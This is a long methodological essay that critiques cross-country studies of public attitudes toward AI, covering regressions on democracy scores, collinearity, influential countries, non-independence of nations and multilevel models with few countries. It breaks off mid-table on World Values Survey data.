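
The last row is meant to compare countries that differ in democracy but are alike in the other ten respects. No such pairs exist among the 47 countries. The regression instead assumes a straight-line relationship between each control and the outcome, estimates all these relationships at once, and attributes to democracy whatever its score predicts beyond the controls.

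### Eleven predictors and 47 countries

Overfitting occurs when a regression has so many predictors that it partly fits the peculiarities of its data. R² rises with every added predictor, even a meaningless one. Democracy alone explains 48.5% of the variance in acceptance. Adding ten columns of random numbers would, on average, explain 10/45 of the remaining 51.5%, raising R² from 0.485 to about 0.60.

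The actual R² of 0.919 is far above 0.60, so the controls do contain real information about acceptance. Adjusted R², which penalises extra predictors, is still about 0.89. Austin and Steyerberg found in *The number of subjects per variable required in linear regression analyses* (2015) that two observations per predictor are enough to estimate coefficients adequately, though estimating R² takes many more. Kiss and Rosa-García have more than four countries per predictor. Overfitting is therefore not a good reason to dismiss their democracy coefficient, provided the regression contains the right predictors and the countries are independent observations.

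The high R² doesn't show that those conditions hold. The three literacy measures contribute most to it, and they come from the same respondents as the outcomes. Differences between countries in panel selection and yes-saying could therefore make literacy and trust correlate even if neither affected the other.

### Democracy, income and "emerging" status

Most of the emerging economies in the survey have lower democracy scores than the advanced ones. The correlation between the score and emerging status is about −0.68. When predictors are correlated like this, a regression has little information for separating their effects, a problem called collinearity.

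Democracy alone accounts for 48.5% of the variance in acceptance (R²) and emerging status alone for 53.2%, but together they account for only 60.6%. The two variables therefore share about 41 percentage points, which the data cannot attribute to one rather than the other.

Kiss and Rosa-García find that acceptance of AI is 0.514 points higher in emerging economies, and that the gap falls by 35%, to 0.335, when they add democracy to the regression. They conclude that democracy partly accounts for the greater acceptance in emerging economies. But adding emerging status to the democracy regression also cuts the democracy coefficient by almost half, from −0.133 to −0.071. It would be just as reasonable to conclude that economic development partly accounts for the association between democracy and lower acceptance.

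Collinearity also makes coefficients sensitive to small decisions. With all the controls included, emerging economies score 0.070 points higher on acceptance than advanced ones. When Kiss and Rosa-García reclassified Hungary, Poland and Romania as advanced because they belong to the European Union (EU), the difference reversed to −0.075. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

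Adding age, sex, education and GDP to the trust regression also raises the standard error of the democracy coefficient from 0.029 to 0.052, even though R² rises from 0.472 to 0.663, which by itself would make the coefficient more precise. The standard error rises because the regression can use only the part of the democracy score that the controls do not predict. Kiss and Rosa-García reran their regressions with scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. The standard errors in that version imply that the ten controls predict about two thirds of the variance in countries' scores. The democracy coefficient depends on the remaining third, so it is about as precise as an estimate from 16 countries whose scores were unrelated to the controls.

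### Controls that democracy may affect

The right controls for the regression depend on what causes what. If wealth makes countries both more democratic and warier of AI, the regression should control for wealth, because otherwise the estimated effect of democracy will include part of the effect of wealth. But if democracy affects attitudes through an intermediate step, controlling for that step removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

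AI literacy could be such a step. Suppose the share of people with AI training is 4 percentage points lower in a country one point higher on the index, perhaps because authoritarian governments promote AI more heavily, and each percentage point of training raises acceptance by 0.02. Each additional point on the index then lowers acceptance by 0.08 through training. If it also lowers acceptance by 0.05 in other ways, its total effect is −0.13, but a regression that controls for training will give −0.05. These two invented effects are close to the first and last coefficients for acceptance in the table, so the drop between those coefficients could mean that the original association was mostly spurious or that the controls removed most of a real effect.

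Literacy may also be a consequence of attitudes, since people who like AI are more likely to take a course in it. If so, controlling for literacy can bias the democracy coefficient in either direction. The effect of the control may also depend on how literacy is measured. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies report more AI training and also more trust. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found the opposite relationship in cross-country data and six further studies. Their explanation is that people who know little about AI are more likely to see it as magical. Controlling for a literacy measure like theirs could change the democracy coefficient in a different way from controlling for the survey's self-reports.

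The same uncertainty applies to education and GDP, which may be causes of democracy, results of it, or both. The estimates in the first and last rows of the table therefore measure different things, and the last is not simply a corrected version of the first. Neither is clearly the effect of democracy.

### Four countries at the low end of the scale

A single country can change the slope of a regression on 47 countries, especially if its democracy score is far from the average, whereas one unusual person hardly matters in a regression on thousands of people. China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt all have very low scores and stand apart in Kiss and Rosa-García's charts.

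Kiss and Rosa-García therefore repeated every regression without these four countries. The relationship became steeper, so the four had not created it. The coefficient for acceptance went from −0.133 to −0.168 without controls, and from −0.046 to −0.068 with all controls. The four countries had been flattening the line because their acceptance of AI, though high, is lower than one would predict from the other 43 countries.

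The size of the association is also uncertain. Excluding 4 of the 47 countries made the fully controlled coefficient about 50% larger for acceptance and about 70% larger for trust. A more systematic check would drop each country in turn and report the range of results.

Kiss and Rosa-García also ran a Huber regression, which gives less weight to countries far from the fitted line. The fully controlled coefficient stayed at −0.046 for acceptance but halved to −0.022 for trust. They write that only this trust estimate loses significance, but in their table the trust estimate with controls for age, sex, education and GDP is not significant either.

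### Neighbours and relatives

The standard errors in all these regressions are calculated as if each country were an independent observation. Saudi Arabia and the UAE share a border, a language and a religion, and both are monarchies. If both publics welcome AI, their common history may be the reason, so counting them as two independent observations would overstate the evidence. The same problem applies to Hungary, Poland and Romania, which share a communist past.

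Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, distinguish two sources of resemblance between nations. Neighbouring countries resemble each other because ideas spread locally and their environments are similar, while shared cultural ancestry can produce resemblance even between countries on different continents. Using the distances between capitals and a family tree of the world's languages, they found that proximity and ancestry often explained more than half of the variation between nations in economic development and cultural values.

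They then simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other, but nearby nations had similar values of each. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about 5% of such datasets. When nearby nations resembled each other strongly, ordinary regression found a relationship in as many as 77%. When the strong resemblance came from shared ancestry instead, the figure was 36%.

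Common remedies often failed. Controlling for latitude left the false-positive rate above 50% when neighbours were very similar, and comparing countries only within continents left it at 35%. Models that allowed nearby countries to be more alike than distant ones reduced it to 23%, and models that allowed the same for countries with closely related languages eliminated the false positives caused by shared ancestry. Both kinds of model could still detect large true relationships.

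Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed 12 published cross-national correlations. After they allowed for proximity and ancestry, six were compatible with no relationship. They caution that they reanalysed only simple versions of the published results, so they cannot reject the original claims outright.

None of Kiss and Rosa-García's checks addresses this problem, but its likely effect differs between their regressions. Without controls, the democracy coefficient in the acceptance regression is more than six times its standard error, so the standard error would have to triple before the result lost significance. With all the controls, an increase of only about a quarter would be enough. The ecological correlation between democracy and acceptance is thus fairly secure, but the claim that it survives the controls is not. The necessary correction needs little new data, and for resemblance between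 neighbours it requires only each country's latitude and longitude.

### The choice of specification

A specification is one complete set of choices about what to include in a regression and how to estimate it. Kiss and Rosa-García used three outcomes, three democracy indices, four sets of controls, samples of 47 or 43 countries, and ordinary or Huber regression, which together allow 144 specifications. Allowing any combination of the ten controls would raise the number to 36,864. Someone could defend each of them, and a researcher who reported only the most striking results could make a weak pattern look strong.

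Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, show that the danger exists even when researchers act in good faith. They gave 73 teams, of 161 researchers in total, the same cross-country survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' results varied considerably. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the data contained six measures of support, from pensions to housing, and more than one measure of immigration. Acceptance and trust are likewise different attitudes, so different results for the two need not be a contradiction.

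Reporting many specifications is the best protection, and Kiss and Rosa-García do this unusually thoroughly for a short paper. The next table shows their main checks, all of which include the ten controls. The coefficients are standardised, so −0.24 means that a country one standard deviation more democratic scores 0.24 standard deviations lower on the outcome. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant at the 5% level.

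| Version | Problem it addresses | Acceptance | Trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main regression | | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.17* |
| Freedom House scores | Choice of index | −0.19 | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| V-Dem scores | Choice of index | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| EIU scores from 2017 | AI changing democracy | −0.19 | −0.30 | −0.18* |
| Four countries excluded | Influential countries | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.29* |
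| Huber regression | Countries far from the line | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.09* |
| Individualism added, 42 countries | Cultural differences | −0.35 | −0.26 | −0.25* |

V-Dem is an academic project that rates countries on their protection of individual liberties and on legal limits to executive power. All 21 estimates are negative, so the sign is unlikely to depend on one convenient choice. The evidence is firmer for acceptance and trustworthiness than for trust, whose coefficient is significant in only two of the seven versions. However, the coefficient for acceptance is not significant in the version that uses V-Dem scores and controls only for age, sex, education and GDP.

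Using democracy scores from 2017 addresses reverse causation. Other research suggests that AI may weaken democratic institutions, so low scores in 2024 could partly be a result of AI, but attitudes in 2024 cannot have changed scores from 2017. The check does not rule out that a country's wealth, history or religion, already in place in 2017, shaped both its politics and its attitudes to AI. The individualism index, which measures how far a society puts personal autonomy before loyalty to the group, controls for one cultural trait but not for shared ancestry in general.

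Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge many of these limits. They describe their results as country-level correlations, not causal effects, and say that a sample of 47 countries limits how many controls they can include. They also warn that the countries without cultural data are not a random subset and that online panels may select different kinds of people in different countries.

### Howell's 31 countries and the case for regulation

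An earlier regression reached a similar result with different survey data. Howell's *WEIRD?* (2025) used the 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries to test whether attitudes to AI vary with WEIRD traits (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues argue that people in such societies rely on formal institutions when dealing with strangers, whereas people elsewhere rely more on family, friends and neighbours. Howell found that in countries with more education, higher incomes and stronger democratic institutions, lower percentages of people said they understood AI, trusted it and expected it to change their lives.

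In a summary for general readers, *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Howell calls the Democracy Index the most reliable predictor. That ranking is uncertain because the WEIRD traits tend to occur together and there are only 31 countries to separate them. When predictors overlap this much, the one measured most accurately can appear the most important even if another has a larger effect. The regression also uses country percentages, so it cannot show the opposite pattern that Ipsos found within countries in the same survey.

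The two studies support each other less than their separate datasets would suggest. Both use the EIU index, many of the same countries, and online panels that are more selective in poorer countries. In *WEIRD Reactions to Privacy Regulation* (2025), Howell notes that the non-WEIRD samples came from the people most likely to have encountered AI, and takes this as evidence that lack of awareness does not explain the difference. But this selection probably makes the democracy coefficient too negative in both studies.

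Howell's most ambitious inference is that the presence of regulation alone changes perceptions, whether or not the rules work. Ipsos had asked whether people were confident that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Howell reports that confidence was about 6 percent higher in EU countries, after allowing for democracy, and fell by 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in the Democracy Index. The 1 percent presumably means one point on the ten-point scale, because otherwise a country scoring 9 would have confidence 150 percent lower than one scoring 6. EU membership would then offset about two points on the index. Howell attributes the EU's advantage to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, in force since 2018.

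The regression cannot establish this. EU countries share a market, a region and much history as well as a privacy law. Many of the equally democratic countries outside the EU are English-speaking, including the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the 6 percent may reflect a difference between continental Europe and the English-speaking world. Britain also kept the GDPR's rules in its own law after leaving the EU, so a variable for EU membership does not separate countries that have these rules from countries that don't. Comparing confidence in the same countries before and after 2018 would have been a better test.

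Howell also suggests that calls for AI regulation may be a feature of democracy rather than a response to harm, noting that incidents in a public database rose by only a third in 2023. But a count of reported incidents is weak evidence of how serious they were, and people may reasonably want rules for harms that have not yet happened. Howell's regression shows where people have less confidence in AI, not whether their doubts are justified, so it cannot support the advice that legislators should regulate demonstrated harms instead of calming fears.

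### What the coefficient means for one person

Unlike income or age, the democracy score is the same for everyone in a country, so it has no within-country slope. In the slope identity from the first section, w equals 1, and the pooled slope across all respondents equals the between-country slope when every country has the same sample size. Without controls, a regression on all 48,340 individuals would therefore give almost the same coefficient as the regression on the 47 country averages. If the samples and answers are comparable, a person living in a country one point higher on the index accepts AI 0.133 points less on average.

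That statement predicts little about any one person. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in acceptance lies between countries, roughly the share for excitement in the Ipsos data. Democracy would then account for 48.5% of that tenth, or about 5% of all the variation among people. If two countries were five points apart on the index, a person picked at random from the less democratic one would be more accepting than a person picked at random from the other about 68% of the time. Using the coefficient from the regression with all the controls, the figure is 56%.

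The coefficient also does not mean that people who value democracy are warier of AI. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people in less democratic countries may grow used to opaque decisions, defer more to authority, or come to defend the institutions they live under. Testing these psychological explanations requires measuring those traits in individuals. The political scientist König has done something close to this for AI in political decision-making, and found that people more committed to liberal democracy support it less. Populists also appear to oppose it. The finding about commitment to liberal democracy fits the country-level pattern, but it concerns a single use of AI and people's beliefs, not the country they live in.

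*European reactions to AI in full and flawed democracies* (Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from 4,004 people in eight countries. People in flawed democracies had more positive attitudes to AI than people in full ones, but trust in AI solutions did not differ significantly. Any other difference between the two small groups of countries could have produced the gap in attitudes, so interviewing more people in the same countries would not settle what effect living in a democracy has.

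## Surveys of twenty economies: what multilevel models add

A regression on country averages, like the one on democracy scores, discards the differences between people in the same country. Researchers who have the individual answers can study differences within and between countries at once. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 32,330 adults in 20 economies (Pew's term for a list that includes Taiwan) whether the development of AI had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society.

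The recent article uses interviews that Pew carried out between December 2019 and March 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew's own report on the subject, *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020), also predates ChatGPT by almost two years. The survey is therefore a baseline for opinion before generative AI, not evidence about opinion now. In 2025 Pew asked about concern and excitement instead, so the two surveys do not form a trend.

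### Opinion in 20 economies before ChatGPT

Among people who chose one of the two answers, 65% said AI had been good for society. Rice and Wu left out the 14% who volunteered "both" or "neither", did not know or refused to answer. The share who said "good" ranged from 43.4% in France to 84.5% in India.

These figures show no sign of the wealth gradient in the Ipsos polls. The four middle-income economies (Brazil, India, Malaysia and Russia) averaged 64%, as did the 16 high-income ones. The five highest shares were all in Asia (India, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan), but Malaysia's 54% was slightly below the 56% in the United States. The gradient may have appeared after 2020, or it may partly reflect Ipsos's use of online panels. Four middle-income economies, with India far above the other three, are too few to settle the question.

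Rice and Wu then estimated how opinion varied with nine individual characteristics, while allowing each economy its own average. The table gives the main results. The last column is the share of variance a predictor accounts for, out of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained.

| Predictor | Difference in share saying "good" | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sees science's effect on society as more positive, one step on a three-point scale | +11 points | 2.0% |
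| Trusts institutions more, one step on a four-point scale | +10 points | 1.3% |
| Man rather than woman | +8 points | 0.8% |
| Thinks government investment in science is worthwhile | +8 points | 0.3% |
| More religious, one standard deviation | about −3 points | 0.4% |
| Economy | – | 5.0% |

Trust here means average trust in the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders. Age made almost no difference. The whole model explains 13.7% of the variance, and Rice and Wu describe the effects as small. They are small in terms of variance, but a person who thinks science has done mostly good is still 22 percentage points more likely to approve of AI than an otherwise similar person who thinks science has done mostly harm.

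Personal characteristics did not explain the differences between economies. After adjustment for them, approval was still 31 points higher in Taiwan than in France. Adjusted comparisons with the United States are less reliable. Rice and Wu standardised education within each economy, which should give it an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the published figures are 0.24 and 1.52, with a maximum of 8. Those figures are consistent with American education having stayed on its original scale. That would also explain why all 19 other economies rank above the United States after the adjustment, although eight ranked below it before.

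The adjusted model used only the 22,397 people who answered every question, about 69% of the sample. People who have no view on whether they trust business leaders, for example, may also think differently about AI.

Wang's *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 20 Countries* (2025) is a second analysis of 20 countries. Flanders and Nungsari cite it as showing that both individual and country-level factors matter. It is harder to establish how much each level matters, and whether an individual characteristic is associated with the same attitude in every country.

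Rice and Wu also ran a separate regression for each economy. The odds of approving of AI are the probability of saying "good" divided by the probability of saying "bad", and an odds ratio is the number by which those odds multiply when a predictor rises by one unit. For trust in institutions, the odds ratio was 1.18 in India and 2.81 in Japan. For someone with an even chance of approving of AI, one more unit of trust would raise that chance to 54% in India and 74% in Japan.

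Part of that spread is noise, since each regression used only about 1,100 people. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.030 on the log scale, which implies roughly 0.13 for a sample a twentieth of the size. The logs of the 20 odds ratios have a standard deviation of 0.23, and subtracting the noise variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.18. The true odds ratio for trust would then lie between about 1.2 and 2.4 in nearly every economy, so trust is associated with approval almost everywhere, but much more strongly in some economies than in others.

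Even the direction of the association between education and attitudes to AI varies by country. Better-educated people were more favourable to AI in Australia (odds ratio 1.42), Japan (1.40) and Britain (1.34), but less favourable in India (0.86).

### The model in equations

Rice and Wu took their methods from a list in Bryan and Jenkins's *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*. They pooled all respondents and corrected the standard errors for similarity among people in the same country, fitted a separate regression for each country, and pooled all respondents with a separate intercept for each country. A separate intercept absorbs everything about a country, including its wealth and politics, so the same regression cannot also include GDP per person or a democracy score. A multilevel model, the remaining method on the list, can include them, and Rice and Wu recommend it for future work.

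Let y be the attitude of person i in country j, and x a characteristic of that person, such as education. The simplest multilevel model has a random intercept:

yᵢⱼ = a + b × xᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here a is the average intercept, uⱼ is the amount by which country j lies above or below it, and eᵢⱼ, with variance σ², is what remains of the individual's answer. The analyst treats the uⱼ as draws from one bell-shaped distribution with variance τ² rather than estimating each one separately. Education has the same slope, b, in every country.

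A random slope removes that restriction by adding a country-specific deviation vⱼ:

yᵢⱼ = a + (b + vⱼ) × xᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The analyst also estimates ω², the variance of vⱼ, which measures how much the slope differs between countries. For trust in institutions in Pew's data, ω would be about 0.18. The model pulls each country's slope towards the average, more strongly when the country's data are noisier. It would reduce Japan's odds ratio for trust from 2.81 to about 2.4 and raise India's from 1.18 to about 1.3.

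To explain why countries differ, the analyst adds a country-level predictor Z, such as GDP per person. It can shift a country's intercept, its slope, or both:

yᵢⱼ = a + c × Zⱼ + uⱼ + (b + d × Zⱼ + vⱼ) × xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The coefficient c is the country-level slope that regressions on country averages estimate. The coefficient d is a cross-level interaction, which measures how an individual-level slope changes with a feature of the country. Suppose Z is national wealth in standard deviations from the average, b is 3 points and d is 2 points. One more step of education is then associated with 3 points more support for AI in a country of average wealth, 5 points more in a country one standard deviation richer, and 1 point more in a country one standard deviation poorer.

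Pew's data contain a hint of an interaction between education and national income, in which more educated people are more likely to approve of AI in rich countries but not in poorer ones. The typical odds ratio for education is about 1.20 in the 16 high-income economies and about 0.99 in the four middle-income ones, a gap of roughly three times its standard error. This pattern was found by looking through a table of 180 odds ratios, so it needs a test on other data. If it held up, it would be a fact about individuals that national averages cannot show.

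### Separating the two slopes

A multilevel model does not by itself keep the within-country slope apart from the between-country slope. In the equations above, b does both jobs. The remedy is to split the characteristic into the country's average, x̄ⱼ, and the person's distance from that average, and to give each part its own coefficient:

yᵢⱼ = a + bW × (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + bB × x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

In the invented survey of nine people in the first section, with income in units of $10,000, the result is

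trust = 80 + 5 × (distance from the country's average) − 5 × (country's average).

This gives 80 + 5 − 20 = 65 for the person in country A who earns $50,000 and 80 − 5 − 30 = 45 for the person in country B with the same income, and both values match the data.

When the analyst enters only income, the model estimates one slope for both the within-country and between-country relationships. Like the pooled slope in the first section, this slope is a weighted average of the two, but a random-intercept model weights each in proportion to how precisely the data determine it. A survey with hundreds of people per country determines the within-country slope very precisely and the between-country slope poorly.

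Suppose a survey has 500 people per country, and 10% of the variation in the attitude and 30% of the variation in income is between countries. Suppose again that the slope is +5 within countries and −5 between them. The pooled regression gives +2.0. The random-intercept model gives the between-country slope a weight of less than 1%, so its estimate is +4.9. That is a good estimate for individuals, but it has the wrong sign for countries.

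In the random-intercept model, the difference between the two slopes ends up in the country terms uⱼ, which become systematically lower in countries with higher average incomes. This breaks one of the assumptions Bryan and Jenkins list, that the country effects are unrelated to the individual predictors.

Adding GDP per person to the model with unsplit incomes causes another misunderstanding. If GDP stands in for average income, the coefficients become +5 for personal income and −10 for GDP. The −10 is the difference between people with the same income in countries of different wealth. The slope between country averages is still −5, because people in richer countries also have higher incomes. An article that reported the effect of "national wealth, controlling for income" as the difference between rich and poor countries would therefore report twice the actual difference.

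Rice and Wu standardise their education score within each economy. This removes the differences between economies, so the score does not merge them with differences between individuals in the same economy. It also means that their adjustment cannot show whether some publics like AI more because they have had more schooling.

### Delegating roles to AI in 35 countries

A more recent study, *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), fitted a multilevel model to an online survey of internet users in 35 countries, conducted from 26 July to 29 August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release. Excluding people who had completed less than half of the questionnaire left 30,994 respondents. They said whether they would accept AI in four roles. The last column of the table compares people whose trust in online information is one standard deviation below average with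 people one standard deviation above.

| Role | Willing, average of 35 countries | Lowest and highest country | Predicted willingness, low and high trust in online information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 76% | 51% and 89% | 82% and 91% |
| Mental-health adviser | 61% | 33% and 86% | 57% and 77% |
| Teacher for one's child | 50% | 25% and 77% | 38% and 62% |
| Doctor | 45% | 26% and 71% | 30% and 55% |

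The companion figure comes from a statement about an AI companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks", which many people would take to mean an assistant. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad term may have inflated willingness.

The model has a random intercept for each country and, because each person rated four roles, another for each respondent. Trust in online information was the strongest individual predictor for all four roles. Optimism about one's own future had a smaller effect, while loneliness and anxiety mattered little. Women were less willing than men in every role, and the gap was largest for the doctor (35% of women against 49% of men).

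After the model adjusted for these individual characteristics, baseline willingness still differed by nearly 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest countries, with Egypt among the most willing and France among the least. Adding the characteristics reduced the variance between countries by 28%, from 0.75 to 0.54 on the log-odds scale.

The remaining variance suggests that 30 points is, if anything, low. A variance of 0.54 is a standard deviation of 0.74. If opinion on a role is evenly split in the average country, acceptance would be 68% in a country one standard deviation above average and 32% in a country one standard deviation below, a gap of about 35 points. A difference of one standard deviation between countries multiplies the odds of accepting AI by about 2.1, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for one standard deviation of trust in online information.

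Yet countries account for a small part of the variation among people. Yankouskaya and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.52, but that figure combines countries and individuals, and is high mostly because each person's four answers resemble each other. Working back from it gives a variance of about 3.0 between people in the same country, compared with 0.54 between countries. Countries therefore account for about 8% of the total variance, close to the 7% in Rice and Wu's data and the 10% or 11% in the Ipsos figures.

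Yankouskaya and colleagues conclude that country context has an independent influence. Their model shows only that the gap does not come from the characteristics it includes, and it does not include religion, education or employment. All four statements also favour AI, so a stronger tendency to agree with any statement would raise a country's baseline in every role. The respondents come from online samples, which Yankouskaya and colleagues say tend to contain too many urban, educated and digitally skilled people.

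Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest explanations such as trust in institutions, shortages of doctors and teachers, and cultural tightness (how strictly a society enforces its norms), but their model includes none of these. They left out country-level predictors because the survey's design and weights did not suit country-level comparisons, and they recommend that later studies add GDP per person, democracy and AI policy. Such a study would have 30,994 respondents but only 35 values of each new predictor.

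### Why thousands of respondents do not replace countries

Bryan and Jenkins describe a two-step method that illustrates the problem. The analyst first fits a regression to individuals, with a separate intercept for each country, and then regresses those intercepts on the country-level predictor. The second regression has only as many observations as there are countries, however many people were surveyed.

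The precision of the country-level slope follows from this. With n respondents in a country, the country's average misses the fitted line by uⱼ, which has variance τ², and by sampling error, which has variance σ²/n. For a regression through J countries, the variance of the slope is then roughly

(τ² + σ²/n) / (J × variance of Z).

Interviewing more people in each country reduces only σ²/n. In a survey like Ipsos's, if about half of respondents answer yes to a yes-or-no question and a tenth of the variance is between countries, τ² is 0.025 and σ² is 0.225. The numerator, τ² + σ²/n, is then 0.02545 with 500 respondents per country and 0.02523 with 1,000. Doubling the respondents per country therefore reduces the variance of the slope by about 1%, while doubling the number of countries halves it.

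The next table gives the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, for the difference in excitement associated with a difference of one standard deviation in GDP per person.

| Countries | 500 respondents each | 1,000 respondents each | Every adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.54 |
| 32 | 2.82 | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| 64 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.98 |

Interviewing every adult in 32 countries would improve the estimate less than adding a single country. Spreading the same 16,000 interviews over 64 countries, with 250 in each, would lower the standard error from 2.82 to 2.01 points, assuming the new countries are as independent of one another as the old ones. The gain would be smaller if they were neighbours of countries already in the survey.

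Larger national samples do help with other questions. They narrow the margin of error for a single country and allow estimates for groups inside it. When a within-country slope is the same everywhere, the precision of its estimate depends on the total number of respondents, so all these surveys give precise estimates of individual-level relationships.

### Simulations with few countries

The formula describes how uncertain an estimate is, but standard software may misreport that uncertainty when there are few countries, because the usual methods rest on theory for large numbers of countries. Stegmueller's *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling?* (2013) tested these methods on simulated data with known coefficients, using between 5 and 30 countries with 500 people in each. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.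 With few countries, it gave biased estimates and confidence intervals that were much too narrow. Stegmueller urged caution below 10 or 15 countries, especially for models with random slopes and cross-level interactions, and recommended Bayesian methods, which combine the data with an explicit prior distribution for each parameter.

To make their simulations more realistic, Bryan and Jenkins modelled working hours and employment on survey data for women in 26 European countries. They kept 1,000 people in each simulated country and varied the number of countries from 5 to 50, with 100 as a benchmark. They concluded that with few countries, estimates of individual-level effects are reliable but estimates of country effects are likely to be unreliable. They explain why in their review of earlier work. Estimates of a country-level coefficient are generally right on average but vary widely. The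 estimated variance between countries tends to be too low, and the standard errors are too small, so a coefficient can look significant when it is not.

Some rules of thumb say a multilevel model needs 10 countries and others say as many as 50, partly because some quantities take more countries to estimate than others. One much-cited set, for linear models, requires 10 groups (here, countries) for unbiased coefficients, 30 for good estimates of the variance between groups, and 50 for accurate standard errors. The AI surveys discussed here cover 20 to 47 countries, so they all meet the first requirement but not the last.

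In *No Need to Turn Bayesian in Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters*, Elff, Heisig and colleagues proved that the coefficient estimates are unbiased in the linear case and attributed the bias Stegmueller had found to chance variation in the simulations. The confidence intervals were indeed too narrow, but two standard corrections largely fix this.

One correction is restricted maximum likelihood, which accounts for the coefficients already estimated from the same countries. With 20 countries and four country-level predictors, the model estimates five coefficients, including the intercept, from 20 points. Ordinary maximum likelihood does not adjust for this, so it underestimates the variance between countries by about 25% and the standard errors by about 13%.

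The other correction replaces the bell curve with a t-distribution, which has wider tails when there are few countries. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. With one country-level predictor, it should extend 2.10 standard errors with 20 countries, 2.31 with 10, and 3.18 with 5.

Stegmueller later agreed with the main conclusions, though some points remained in dispute. Analysts of AI surveys can therefore use ordinary methods if their software applies the corrections. The corrected intervals have accurate coverage but can still be wide. With 20 countries and the Ipsos-like figures above, the corrected interval for the wealth gradient extends about 7.5 points on either side of the estimate, so a survey of that size could easily miss a real difference of 5 points per standard deviation of GDP.

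All these methods treat the countries as draws from a common distribution, which Bryan and Jenkins call a strong and potentially unrealistic assumption. Polling companies choose countries by market and cost. Neighbouring countries also resemble each other, which weakens multilevel models just as it weakens regressions on country averages.

### Leaving out the random slopes

Many analysts let only the intercepts vary and assume that each individual characteristic has the same slope in all countries. Heisig, Schaeffer and Giesecke argued in *The Costs of Simplicity* (2017) that multilevel models may benefit from relaxing this assumption, even for control variables. Their simulations indicate that assuming equal slopes makes estimates of country effects less precise, especially when slopes differ greatly, populations differ in composition and there are few countries.

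Across the 20 economies, better-educated people were more favourable to AI on average, but in India they were slightly less favourable. An analyst who used the average slope to adjust India's figure for its level of schooling would move it in the wrong direction. Such errors differ from country to country, so they add noise to the intercepts the analyst wants to compare.

The problem is worse for a cross-level interaction. Testing whether trust in institutions matters more in richer countries in effect means regressing 20 trust slopes, one per country, on GDP. The slopes vary around the fitted line because of sampling error (variance about 0.018 in Pew's data) and real differences between countries (about 0.033). A model without a random slope accounts only for the sampling error, so its standard error for the interaction is about 60% of the correct one, and a test meant to have a 5% false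 positive rate has a rate of about 24%.

Interviewing more people makes false positives more common. With twice as many respondents in each economy, the sampling variance halves while the real differences between economies stay the same, and the false positive rate rises to about 36%. Analyzing a very large survey of a few dozen countries without random slopes can therefore easily produce an interaction that does not exist.

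The estimate for individuals also becomes less precise. The standard error of trust's average log odds ratio would be 0.030 if the slope were the same everywhere, but it is about 0.050 if the 20 economies are treated as a sample of places where the slope differs. The average effect of trust, roughly 0.5, is still ten times the larger standard error, but a weaker predictor might no longer be distinguishable from zero.

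Yankouskaya and colleagues did not fit random slopes for countries. To avoid overstating their certainty, they repeatedly resampled whole countries, which lets the standard errors reflect slopes that differ between countries. But they report one odds ratio per role for trust in online information, so a health ministry in one of the 35 countries cannot tell whether that figure applies to its own public.

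An analyst also cannot let every slope vary. Rice and Wu have nine individual predictors, so a model with a random intercept and a random slope for each would have to estimate 55 variances and covariances from 20 economies. The case for a random slope is strongest for the individual predictor in a cross-level interaction, because leaving its slope fixed produces false findings. The next strongest case is for controls whose effects plainly differ between countries, which in Pew's data would include education.

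## The World Values Survey and a study of occupational fears: whether findings transfer

A multilevel model can estimate how much an association varies among the countries in a survey. Governments and companies often want to apply a finding about individuals to a country that the survey left out. Flanders and Nungsari tested whether findings transfer in this way, using the eighth wave of the World Values Survey, which began in January 2024 and runs until 2026. Their provisional data, from April 2026, cover 24 countries. Of the 33,803 people who called AI either good or bad for humanity, 57.4% said it was good.

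### Optimism about science, within countries and between them

Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their people's values, such as religiosity, respect for authority and support for personal choice. They left opinions about AI out of the sorting, so the sorting itself did not make the groups differ on AI. They also measured optimism about science by asking whether science and technology make the world better or worse off.

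| Group | Countries | Say AI is good | Average optimism about science | Change in share saying "good" per standard deviation of science optimism, within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | Lowest | about −4 points (imprecise) |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | In between | +8.0 points |
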